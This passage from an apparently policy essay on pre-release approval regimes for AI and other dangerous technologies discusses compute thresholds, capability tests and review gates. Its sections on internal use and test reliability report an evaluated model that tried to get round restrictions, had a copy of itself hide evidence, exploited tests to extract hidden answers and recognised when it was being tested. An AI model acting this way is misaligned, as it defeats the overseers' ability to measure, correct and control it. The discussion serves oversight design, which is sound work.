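An agency could adapt this procedure to decide whether the engineer may sell her DNA machine. She would file a description of what it can make, how fast it works, who could buy it, and what would stop a customer from making a dangerous sequence. In place of patent claims, she would list the uses she wanted permission for, and any other use would need a new application. Specialist examiners would apply a written standard, such as whether the machine would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. They would give reasons for their decision, and she could appeal.

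A danger examiner would still find it useful to search for earlier work. Patent examiners refuse an invention that textbooks already describe, but a danger examiner might approve such a method because keeping it secret would protect nobody. It would be harder to decide whether a competent person could assemble a dangerous method from scattered papers. Patent examiners face a similar question when they judge whether an invention is obvious, and they neglect it when they are short of time.

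A written review works best when experts can judge the danger from documents alone. A chemist can learn a lot from the steps of a synthesis, and a chip's specification gives its speed. A description of an AI model is much less informative, because even its developers have to run it to find out what it can do. For AI models, patent-style examiners could sort applications and check the developer's evidence, but somebody would still have to test the models.

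Several patent rules would have to change for a danger agency. Patent examiners must now write reasons for a refusal but not for an approval, which makes approval the easier choice when they are busy. A danger agency should require reasons for both, limit how often a company can resubmit the same thing, and charge the same fee whatever it decides. Wasserman told a Senate committee that the USPTO can cover a budget shortfall by granting more patents, because it collects further fees on those it grants. He said research suggests it does so. The long wait would also be a problem, because an AI developer could replace a model several times in the 22 months the patent office now takes to send a first reply.

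The larger difficulty is that patent applications are voluntary. The engineer applies because she wants a monopoly, and if she kept her design a trade secret instead, the security screeners would never see it. A danger review would offer her only permission to do what she could otherwise do freely. Applications would therefore have to be compulsory, as reports of atomic inventions are, and the agency would need inspectors to find people who hadn't applied. Scherer's idea of limited liability for certified products could give honest companies another reason to apply, but it wouldn't attract someone who intended to cause harm.

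Competitors also have a reason to look for the office's mistakes, because a wrongly granted patent can reduce their sales. They can do this because the office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, which on current averages is before the examiner's first reply. Publication teaches the public how the invention works, and the inventor may get a temporary monopoly in return.

Publishing applications by default would be wrong for dangerous knowledge. A detailed method for making a virus spread more easily could do harm as soon as anyone publishes it, even if the agency later refuses permission to use it. The agency should keep technical details confidential and publish its decisions with as much of the reasoning as is safe. Competitors couldn't check what was withheld, so outside experts with security clearance would need to re-examine a sample of approvals. To avoid the near-automatic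 renewal of secrecy orders, someone other than the official who imposed the secrecy should decide whether to extend it. The files would also be an obvious target for thieves, so it might be better for examiners to read the most dangerous material at the applicant's premises without taking a copy.

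## Deciding what must be reviewed

If applications are compulsory, the engineer with the DNA machine has to know whether she must file one. A rule covering every machine that makes DNA would include hers, along with many that could never make anything dangerous. Limiting the rule to machines above a certain size might exclude a small new design that could make something dangerous.

Failing to cover dangerous work seems a worse mistake than covering harmless work, because nobody examines what the law leaves out. But covering too much can also lead to dangerous work being approved. Patent examiners with less time per application searched less and approved more, and an agency that has to review thousands of harmless machines might likewise rush its review of a dangerous one.

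A law can determine what must be reviewed by naming specific items, setting a technical threshold, or considering a product's capabilities, its intended use, or the size of its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends starting with the measure that best matches the law's purpose, then checking how early it can be known, how hard it is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Without outside verification, companies may decide that a law doesn't apply to them. The report cites an earlier New York rule on AI that left this decision to companies, many of which then disclosed nothing.

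### Named items

The simplest way to decide what must be reviewed is to list it. American laboratories must register before they hold a select agent, which is a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, and the treaty against chemical weapons has its own schedules of chemicals. A laboratory manager can look up a name before any work starts and learn whether the rule applies. But a list leaves out anything unknown when it was written, such as a newly discovered virus.

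Under American chemical law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance not listed counts as new, and a company must notify the agency before manufacturing it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that AI law could likewise separate familiar models from unfamiliar ones, with models leaving the unfamiliar category as regulators came to understand them.

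A list of this kind covers products nobody anticipated, but it also sends every harmless new product to the agency. It can also be too lenient on old products, since a well-understood substance may still be dangerous. For AI, where developers release new versions all the time, it would work only with a very quick first check.

### Training compute

A technical threshold works best when it measures the harm directly. US law limits lead in products for children 12 and under to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can test. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so lawmakers have used training compute instead.

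*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the case for using training compute to decide which models need review. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to define and verify. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so review could be required at that point.

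The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York adopted California's language in March 2026 and Illinois has matched it. These laws impose duties such as publishing a safety plan, but none requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

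The higher figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded. At the time, the most capable models had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, so 10²⁶ was a guess at where the next generation would begin. No research had found that models become dangerous at that level. Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

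Biden's order also set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This was sensible because a small, specialised model can still pose a serious biological risk.

Deciding which compute to count is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a run that crashed, or try an expensive technique that achieves nothing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that counting only the final, complete run, or leaving out abandoned branches, would let developers hide a large part of their work.

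Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses another 10²⁴ to train a small model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. If only the second training run counts, the small model falls well below both the European and the American thresholds for general-purpose models, although it may have much of the large model's ability. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would also count the large model's compute. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March amendments removed that provision.

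Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold based on training compute does not count this later use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

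Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that once took *C* FLOP takes *C* ÷ *gᵗ* after *t* years. If *g* is 3, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, just above the European threshold. If *g* is 6, it takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore need as little as 3.6 × 10²⁴ or as much as 3 × 10²⁵. Even this range may be too narrow for a regulator, because the estimate is based on how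 well models released up to 2023 predicted text. The compute needed for a model that can find software flaws or plan an experiment could fall at a different rate.

The 2023 threshold is now three years old. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a model could reach the level that threshold stood for with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, and both the American and the European thresholds would miss it. Meanwhile, the largest developers keep spending more, and a growing number of ordinary commercial models cross the thresholds. A fixed threshold can therefore come to include models that don't need review while missing others that do.

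Two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, show how wording affects which models a law covers. The May version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP *or* likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing, so it would have included models that reached that performance with less. The final version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train. This would have protected small developers as computing became cheaper, but it would also have exempted models that performed as well with less computing.

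Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should at most be an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. That seems right, provided the threshold is low enough that dangerous models are among those examined.

### Measuring what a model can do

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, selects models by measured capability instead. It requires officials to develop classified tests of advanced cyber ability and set a threshold for them. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The amount of compute is irrelevant, so a small model that is good at breaking into networks could qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking.

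Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to look harmless on them. But it also prevents a developer from working out alone whether its model is covered, though the order allows it to ask while the model is still under development. ARI, an advocacy group that wants more federal oversight, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". A company that can't see the standard can't tell whether officials are applying it equally to its competitors. An agency could publish the kinds of ability it tests and the level that concerns it while keeping the questions secret.

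The agency also can't use capability tests to decide who needs permission to start training, because nobody can run them until a model is at least partly trained. By then, the model may already be worth stealing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. An agency could remove much of that incentive by requiring a standard set of tests for every model above a low compute threshold. Developers might still test half-heartedly, so outsiders would have to repeat some of the tests.

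### Going by the intended use

American law decides whether a product is a drug largely by its intended use. A company that sells a herb to treat depression is selling a drug, even if cooks can buy the same herb as seasoning. This test works because sellers have to tell customers what a product is for, and the FDA can read their advertisements.

Rules based on use miss the worst cases, because someone planning an attack doesn't advertise it. Such rules can also cover far too much, because people use general-purpose models for almost everything. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions had a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of the bill, think a business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have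 needed both, because an algorithm chose who saw the post. A court might have read the bill more narrowly.

Reviewing AI by its use also misses some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a customer who later uses it to answer emails cannot find out. In biology, an experiment that a scientist truthfully says is for a vaccine may still produce a more dangerous virus. An agency can make better use of the declared purpose by limiting a permission it has already decided to require, as when the engineer lists which customers and kinds of DNA her machine is for.

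### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage based on the company rather than the model or its uses. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Banking law already has a rule of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues note that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny because of their size, whatever loans they make.

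They argue that this suits a fast-changing industry. Drugs stay much the same after they leave the factory, but bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight, and they think AI companies are more like banks. Spending is easier for a legislator to follow than training methods, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

Rules for companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that owns two models. One is a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, and the other is much weaker but trained on such knowledge. Each might pass review on its own, but together they could be a serious threat.

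A company could try to escape review by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would add up the revenue of affiliated companies to prevent this kind of evasion.

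That draft covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and whose corporate group had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. Further duties would start at $500 million. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would not be covered.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a combined test that mostly closes this gap. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with no sales could still qualify through its research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the firms the test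 would cover.

But a company that spent $900 million on research and earned $400 million would be exempt no matter how capable its model was. Bommasani and colleagues warn against using ordinary measures of company size because small organisations, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Part of their criticism is that crude measures, such as the number of employees, would also cover large companies that are only trying AI out. A test based on AI spending would exclude those companies, but it would still miss a developer that builds a capable model on a small budget.

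Modified models are harder still. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards for a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and no sensible size test would cover that person. The practical answer is to review the original developer's decision to publish the model, assuming that strangers will modify it, because nobody can control access to the model after publication.

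Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be enough once models well behind the frontier can help people make weapons, and that they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Restricting who may possess them would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without other countries' cooperation. They put more hope in strengthening infrastructure against attack.

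How much this matters depends on how long small developers take to catch up. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years, even if computing became no cheaper. A rule that covers only large firms might therefore provide a couple of years to prepare defences. That time would be valuable, but other developers would still need to be monitored.

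Approval regulation must also define which events require permission, since a test of company size can't identify them and the agency could hardly approve a company only once. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered firms might have to disclose any major decision likely to make their systems substantially more capable or more dangerous, whether or not the result counts as a "new model". An agency could require approval for the same decisions. That would avoid arguments about where one model ends and the next begins, but the agency would have to argue about which decisions count as major.

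### Who can move the line, and how fast

If a statute sets the threshold, only the legislature can change it. An agency can usually act faster, but the ordinary American procedure still takes several months to several years, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The agency must publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and issue a final rule, which normally takes effect 30 to 60 days later. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. If the compute needed for some ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that was right when proposed will be nine times too high when it takes effect two years later.

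Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait before restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure in advance or set a deadline for the new rule.

The European Commission may itself amend the AI Act's threshold, and the Act expressly lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. It can also designate a single model below the threshold, for example after an alert from a panel of scientists. Designation is probably the faster way to deal with a surprising model, because it doesn't require changing the general rule. California's law, according to Maldonado, requires only an annual reassessment. Anthropic would have an agency review its criteria at least once a year.

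An agency needs the power to change its threshold and to replace the measure if it stops working. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. SB 1047 would have repeated the mistake by letting an agency change its compute threshold but not replace compute with another measure.

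Congress would need to grant the wider power explicitly. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so a judge would now decide which definition was better. A law that left "frontier model" vague and didn't specify who should define it would be open to a similar lawsuit.

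Lawmakers also disagree, often without saying so, about what the threshold for review should depend on. Maldonado wants a definition that moves with the frontier and keeps the covered group small. That makes sense for studying unfamiliar models but less sense for preventing an epidemic, because a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. For dangers of that kind, the agency should raise the threshold only when it has evidence that the older models are harmless or that defences against them have improved.

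### Tiers, exemptions and expiry dates

Tiers allow an agency to set a low threshold for a first check without fully reviewing every model above it. Suppose a full review took ten people three months. Reviewing the 200 models that Epoch expects above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 would then take 500 person-years. If two people could instead run a quick standard test on each model in a week, and one model in ten then needed a full review, the total would be about 58 person-years. These staffing figures are invented, and the saving is worthwhile only if the quick test rarely misses a dangerous model.

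The lowest tier could require only registration, the next one the standard tests, and the highest one approval. The power to refuse can be narrower than the duty to test. Anthropic has since turned its framework into a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most covered models would presumably never come close to that threshold.

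Exemptions reduce the number of harmless products under review, but they should be based on evidence about the product, not just the applicant's size. A university that trains a large model to forecast the weather should get a quick exemption, but one that alters a dangerous virus should not. Under the European approach, a model above the threshold is presumed risky unless its developer shows otherwise, so the party that knows most about the model has to prove it is harmless.

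An exemption should also end when the product changes. Under the House draft, a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, is a "substantial modification" if it is significant and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is a little circular, because someone must assess the change to know whether a new assessment is necessary. A list of changes that always count, starting with publishing the weights, would be easier to follow.

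Expiry dates are useful for correcting both errors, but letting the threshold expire is risky. When an exemption lapses, its holder must apply again. If the threshold lapses before officials agree on a replacement, no dangerous model has to be reviewed. SB 1047 avoided this by keeping its original definition in place until the responsible agency adopted a new one.

To respond to sudden discoveries, an agency could add an item to the review list immediately and let the addition expire unless the agency completed the normal procedure. Under American drug law, the Drug Enforcement Administration can already control a newly abused substance for two years while it gathers evidence for a permanent decision. Renewing a temporary addition should require new evidence, or these additions could become as permanent as the patent office's secrecy orders.

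The best mix of methods differs between fields. Lists can cover many pathogens and chemicals because these have stable names, but new or altered ones need a second rule. For AI models, the most promising approach seems to be to require capability tests for any model above a low compute threshold and to place separate duties on the largest developers.

| Method | AI models | Chips | Pathogens | Chemicals |
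|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named items | Out of date after almost every release | Clear for known products, but a maker can alter a design to escape | Quick and clear, but misses new or altered organisms | Quick and clear, but misses new compounds |
| Technical threshold | Training compute is a good first filter that needs frequent changes | Processing speed is easy to check, but limits age quickly | Quantity means little, because a tiny sample can grow | Annual output is easy to inspect, but small amounts can still kill |
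| Measured capability | Closest to the danger, but only available once training is under way | Depends on how many chips the owner links together | Ability to spread or kill matters most, but measuring it can be dangerous | Toxicity tests are well established |
| Intended use | Too broad for general-purpose models, but useful for limiting a permission | Buyers can lie or resell | The same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon | Can cover any chemical meant as a weapon, but intent is hard to prove |
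| Size of developer | Suits the frontier, but misses small firms and modified models | Suits the few makers of advanced chips, but misses resellers | Poor, because a small laboratory can do dangerous work | Suits bulk production, but misses a small workshop |

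## What a review of an AI model would examine

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model called Heron, which will write software, use websites and help scientists plan experiments. Training will take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the American and European thresholds. Under approval regulation, the company would need permission several times before releasing Heron to the public, and again whenever it changed the model significantly.

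*Certified Safe* (2024), an early and detailed plan for such a review, adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. It would require approval before training and again before deployment, then inspections while the model is in use. The table below mostly follows that plan but adds a separate review before internal use. The time limits are suggestions, and the agency would need enough staff to meet them.

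| Gate | What the company files | Who tests | What stops Heron | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Design, data, planned compute, predicted abilities and security plan | Agency experts check the predictions, and inspectors visit the data centre | Predictions the company can't justify, or weak security | 30 days |
| Before internal use | A list of users, tools and connected systems, with a plan for containing and monitoring the model | Outside specialists try to break out of the test environment | A way out, or a monitoring system that misses the attempt | 1 to 2 weeks |
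| Before release | Test results and a safety case for each proposed use | The company, while the agency repeats a secret sample of the tests | Any requirement the company can't show that Heron meets | Up to 6 weeks |
| After a major change | A description of the change and new test results | The company for small changes, the agency for large ones | A result outside the limits already agreed | No wait for changes agreed in advance, up to 4 weeks for others |

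### Before a large training run

The company's application would describe Heron's design, its training data and how the company plans to deploy it. It would also cover the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of every data centre that would hold the model. A board of agency officials and independent experts would decide whether training could begin.

The company would also have to predict how capable Heron will become. *Certified Safe* would require it to state in advance how well each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, will do on particular tests, with a margin of error. Suppose the company predicts that Heron will solve 20% to 30% of a set of hacking problems a third of the way through training. If the checkpoint solves 60%, the company must revise its later predictions and may have to strengthen its security. If Heron already matches the best models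 at that point and is still improving quickly, the board can pause the run. The company therefore risks a pause if it underestimates Heron, and paying for protection it doesn't need if it overestimates it.

Researchers can forecast a model's average performance fairly well from its compute and data. They are worse at forecasting particular abilities, which sometimes appear suddenly, so the checkpoint tests matter more than the original predictions.

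The main reason to review a model before it is built is the risk of theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from security level 1 to level 5. At the time, no AI company met level 3, so none could be expected to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee from stealing a model. Defences may have improved since, but a company can't protect a model once someone has copied it.

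Belfield would introduce this review gradually. Companies would first tell the government about planned training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He expects this to add little work, because companies plan such expensive runs carefully anyway. He is probably right about the paperwork, but waiting for a decision could leave costly chips idle.

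The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, would require developers to give notice of large training runs but place the approval decision just before wide release. It argues that nobody has yet established what safe development looks like, so a regulator should start with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then tighten the requirements as it learns. Whether this approach is enough depends largely on how much harm a model can do before release.

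### Before internal use

A model can cause trouble inside a company before any customer uses it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI told METR about incidents it had found by monitoring its internal use of the model. In some, the model tried to get round restrictions or to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

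Heron needs a separate check before the company connects it to tools, even just for testing. A review held only at release would come too late if the model misbehaves while employees are testing or using it. Approval before training might not help either, because the board would be judging plans and could miss a test that the company configured badly months later.

Testing can itself be dangerous, because a capable model might escape the protected environment that *Certified Safe* recommends for dangerous experiments. During METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into some of its submissions to reveal hidden parts of the test. It did not escape by doing this, but a model that exploits its test might also try to break through the barriers around it.

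The agency should therefore have outside specialists attack the test environment before Heron goes into it. Heron could then start with tests that need no tools and get more access only after the monitoring system had caught deliberate attempts to escape. The company would also have to show how quickly it could shut everything down.

Once testing is under way, employees will want to use Heron for their own work. *Certified Safe* counts this as deployment, although it would adjust the requirements to suit the users. Trusted employees, for example, might need less protection from biased answers than the public. But an AI company's employees can use a model to build its successor, and they may give it access to valuable code. The filing should therefore list both the people who can use Heron and the systems it can reach.

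A company could ignore this gate by copying Heron as soon as the supervised training ended and secretly giving the copy to its engineers. *Certified Safe* describes this as one of the hardest problems for approval regulation. Inspectors can detect a huge training run by the equipment it needs, but running the finished model takes much less. The plan relies heavily on legal protection for employees who report secret use. Evaluators working inside the company might also notice it.

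### Before release

While Heron trains, the agency and the company would agree on what Heron must do to earn approval and which tests would show this. Aviation rules can be very exact. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must also meet special conditions, and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger airliner, had 32 of them. Heron's ability to use websites might call for a special condition.

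A complete list would be much harder to write for AI than for aviation, where the rules contain thousands of conditions and draw on decades of flights and crashes. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that an AI agency could leave out a danger nobody had thought of, or treat several dangers separately when the main danger comes from their combination.

Much of the evidence would come from capability tests, which measure what Heron can do. The testers have to try hard to get its best performance, because a low score from a careless test is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve. They should give Heron the tools its customers will have and allow it repeated attempts. If customers will be able to train it further, the testers should do that too.

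Other specialists would try to get Heron to help with something forbidden, a practice known as red teaming. Red teaming matters because a company may want to release a model that it knows has dangerous abilities. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI treated all three models in that family as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and launched them with safeguards intended to reduce the danger. A reviewer would have to judge whether those safeguards worked, which a capability test alone can't show.

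The review would also examine security tests, in which hired attackers try to steal Heron's weights. If they succeed, real attackers might too, and could then run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear regulators already ask for one. In Heron's safety case, the company might argue that offering the model through a chat service would not substantially help anyone make a biological weapon. It could support this by showing that Heron lacks the knowledge to help, or that its safeguards stop it from helping. If the company relied on the safeguards, it would also have to show that nobody could steal the weights. Each of these claims would need its own evidence, so a reviewer could see which test results the argument depended on.

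Safety cases can go wrong when several claims fail for the same reason. Suppose Heron has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, a filter checks its answers, and the company screens its customers. Suppose also, for illustration, that each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the safeguards fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same requests defeat every safeguard, one in ten gets through. A reviewer should therefore always ask for tests of the safeguards together.

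The agency would watch some of the company's experiments and repeat a sample, without saying in advance which ones it had chosen. It would also have full access to the model and run some private tests. If Heron failed a requirement, the company could provide more evidence, alter the model, or ask for a narrower permission, perhaps one that excluded helping scientists. An altered model would have to repeat many of the tests. Approval would come with a document listing the permitted uses, and any other deployment would be illegal.

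The Ada Lovelace Institute also suggests releasing models in stages, beginning with a small group such as vetted researchers. Connor Dunlop, who wrote its study with Merlin Stein, told Tech Policy Press that it was better to learn from such a group than to test on the general public, because a wide release is very hard to roll back.

The agency would have to do all this quickly. *Certified Safe* assumed that developers released a new generation of models every one or two years. Even at that pace, a ten-month review like the FDA's could take up most of the time before the next generation. The agency would need to settle the requirements during training and check results as they came in, leaving only the last tests and the final decision for the end.

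### How far the tests can be trusted

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of work for a skilled person. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

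| How the cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots, a difference that would make anyone suspect the scale.

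If an agency refused permission to models with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the usual scoring method and fail if cheating counted as success. The agency would have to choose the scoring method before seeing the results, or companies would argue for whichever one suited them. It should also consider the cheating itself, because exploiting a flaw in a test shows a skill that is useful for hacking and a tendency to break rules, even if it doesn't show that the model can do the task.

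METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgement seems reasonable, but this evidence is much weaker than a successful test, and a reviewer using it would rely on figures from the company under review.

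Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *Certified Safe* describes a similar problem with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned about the devices in 2015 from an employee who defied his supervisors. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, in which case no employee could report it.

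METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An agency would therefore need to know how a company had achieved a good result. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models to make their written reasoning look better, because such training could teach a model to conceal its aims. A regulator could require every company to follow this practice. But METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

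METR had much less authority than a regulator would. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agency would need a legal right to see the evidence and publish its findings.

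Even before these results, researchers had concluded that tests are useful but can't establish on their own that a product is safe. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* describes their study, which drew on published research and interviews with developers, testing companies, academics and campaigners.

A bad test result can still be a good reason to refuse approval, because a model that exceeds its authority in a test may well do so in use. A good result is weaker evidence, since the model may only have recognised the test. Heron's developer might withhold the model after a bad result without a regulator's order. But the company could later change its mind, and a competitor with the same results could release its own model.

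### Changes after approval

The company will fine-tune Heron, which means training it a little further to improve its answers or correct a fault, and will connect it to new tools. Even if the company doesn't change the model, other people may find better ways to use it. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes repeating the capability tests from time to time, using the best methods then available. The company would have to report incidents and near misses, and the agency could suspend or revoke its approval.

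If the company wanted to fine-tune Heron to fix a safety problem, it would notify the agency and could usually keep the model running while testers repeated a sample of the tests. This makes sense because a long wait would leave a known fault in place. But the fix might do damage, for example by weakening another safeguard, so the sample should cover more than the original fault.

Since 2022, American law has let the FDA handle frequent changes to a medical device by approving a plan for them together with the device itself. The maker describes the changes it expects, how it will test them and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application. For example, software that looks for strokes in brain scans might learn from the images of a new scanner, provided that its accuracy stayed above an agreed level. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly wants AI developers to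 declare planned and foreseeable changes in their first risk assessment.

Heron's plan could allow weekly fine-tuning as long as the model's scores on a fixed set of dangerous tasks did not rise by more than an agreed amount. Connecting Heron to laboratory equipment, giving it much more training or publishing its weights would need a new application. A plan like this works better for a stroke detector, which does one job that doctors can measure, than for a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning that makes Heron better at chemistry homework might also improve dangerous chemistry skills that the fixed tasks do not cover.

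Small changes can also add up, as they did in the chain of similar devices that led to surgical mesh. If the agency compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a 1% rise in some measure of danger every week, that measure could rise 68% in a year. The company should compare each new version with the last one the agency reviewed in full.

### When the developer publishes the weights

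If Heron runs only on the company's computers, the agency can revoke its approval and the company can switch the model off. If an attack has already happened, this may prevent another. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the agency can't reverse an approval to publish as it could later reverse a refusal. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes making hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face withdraw harmful models, which would make Heron harder to find but wouldn't delete the copies on people's own machines. The company couldn't correct faults in those copies, see what people did with them or restore safeguards that someone had removed.

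Reviewers should therefore test Heron after retraining it to stop refusing requests. They also have to consider tools that don't exist yet. If better software makes a hosted model more dangerous, a later test can reveal this and the agency can change the permitted uses. The agency has to leave a margin for such improvements before it approves a model for publication.

A cautious agency could let the company offer Heron on its own computers for six months and then apply to publish the weights, using what it had learned from real customers. The delay would hold back outside researchers, who can study and adapt an open-weight model without asking its developer. It would achieve less if a foreign developer had already published an equally capable model.

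## How governments have reviewed AI models before release

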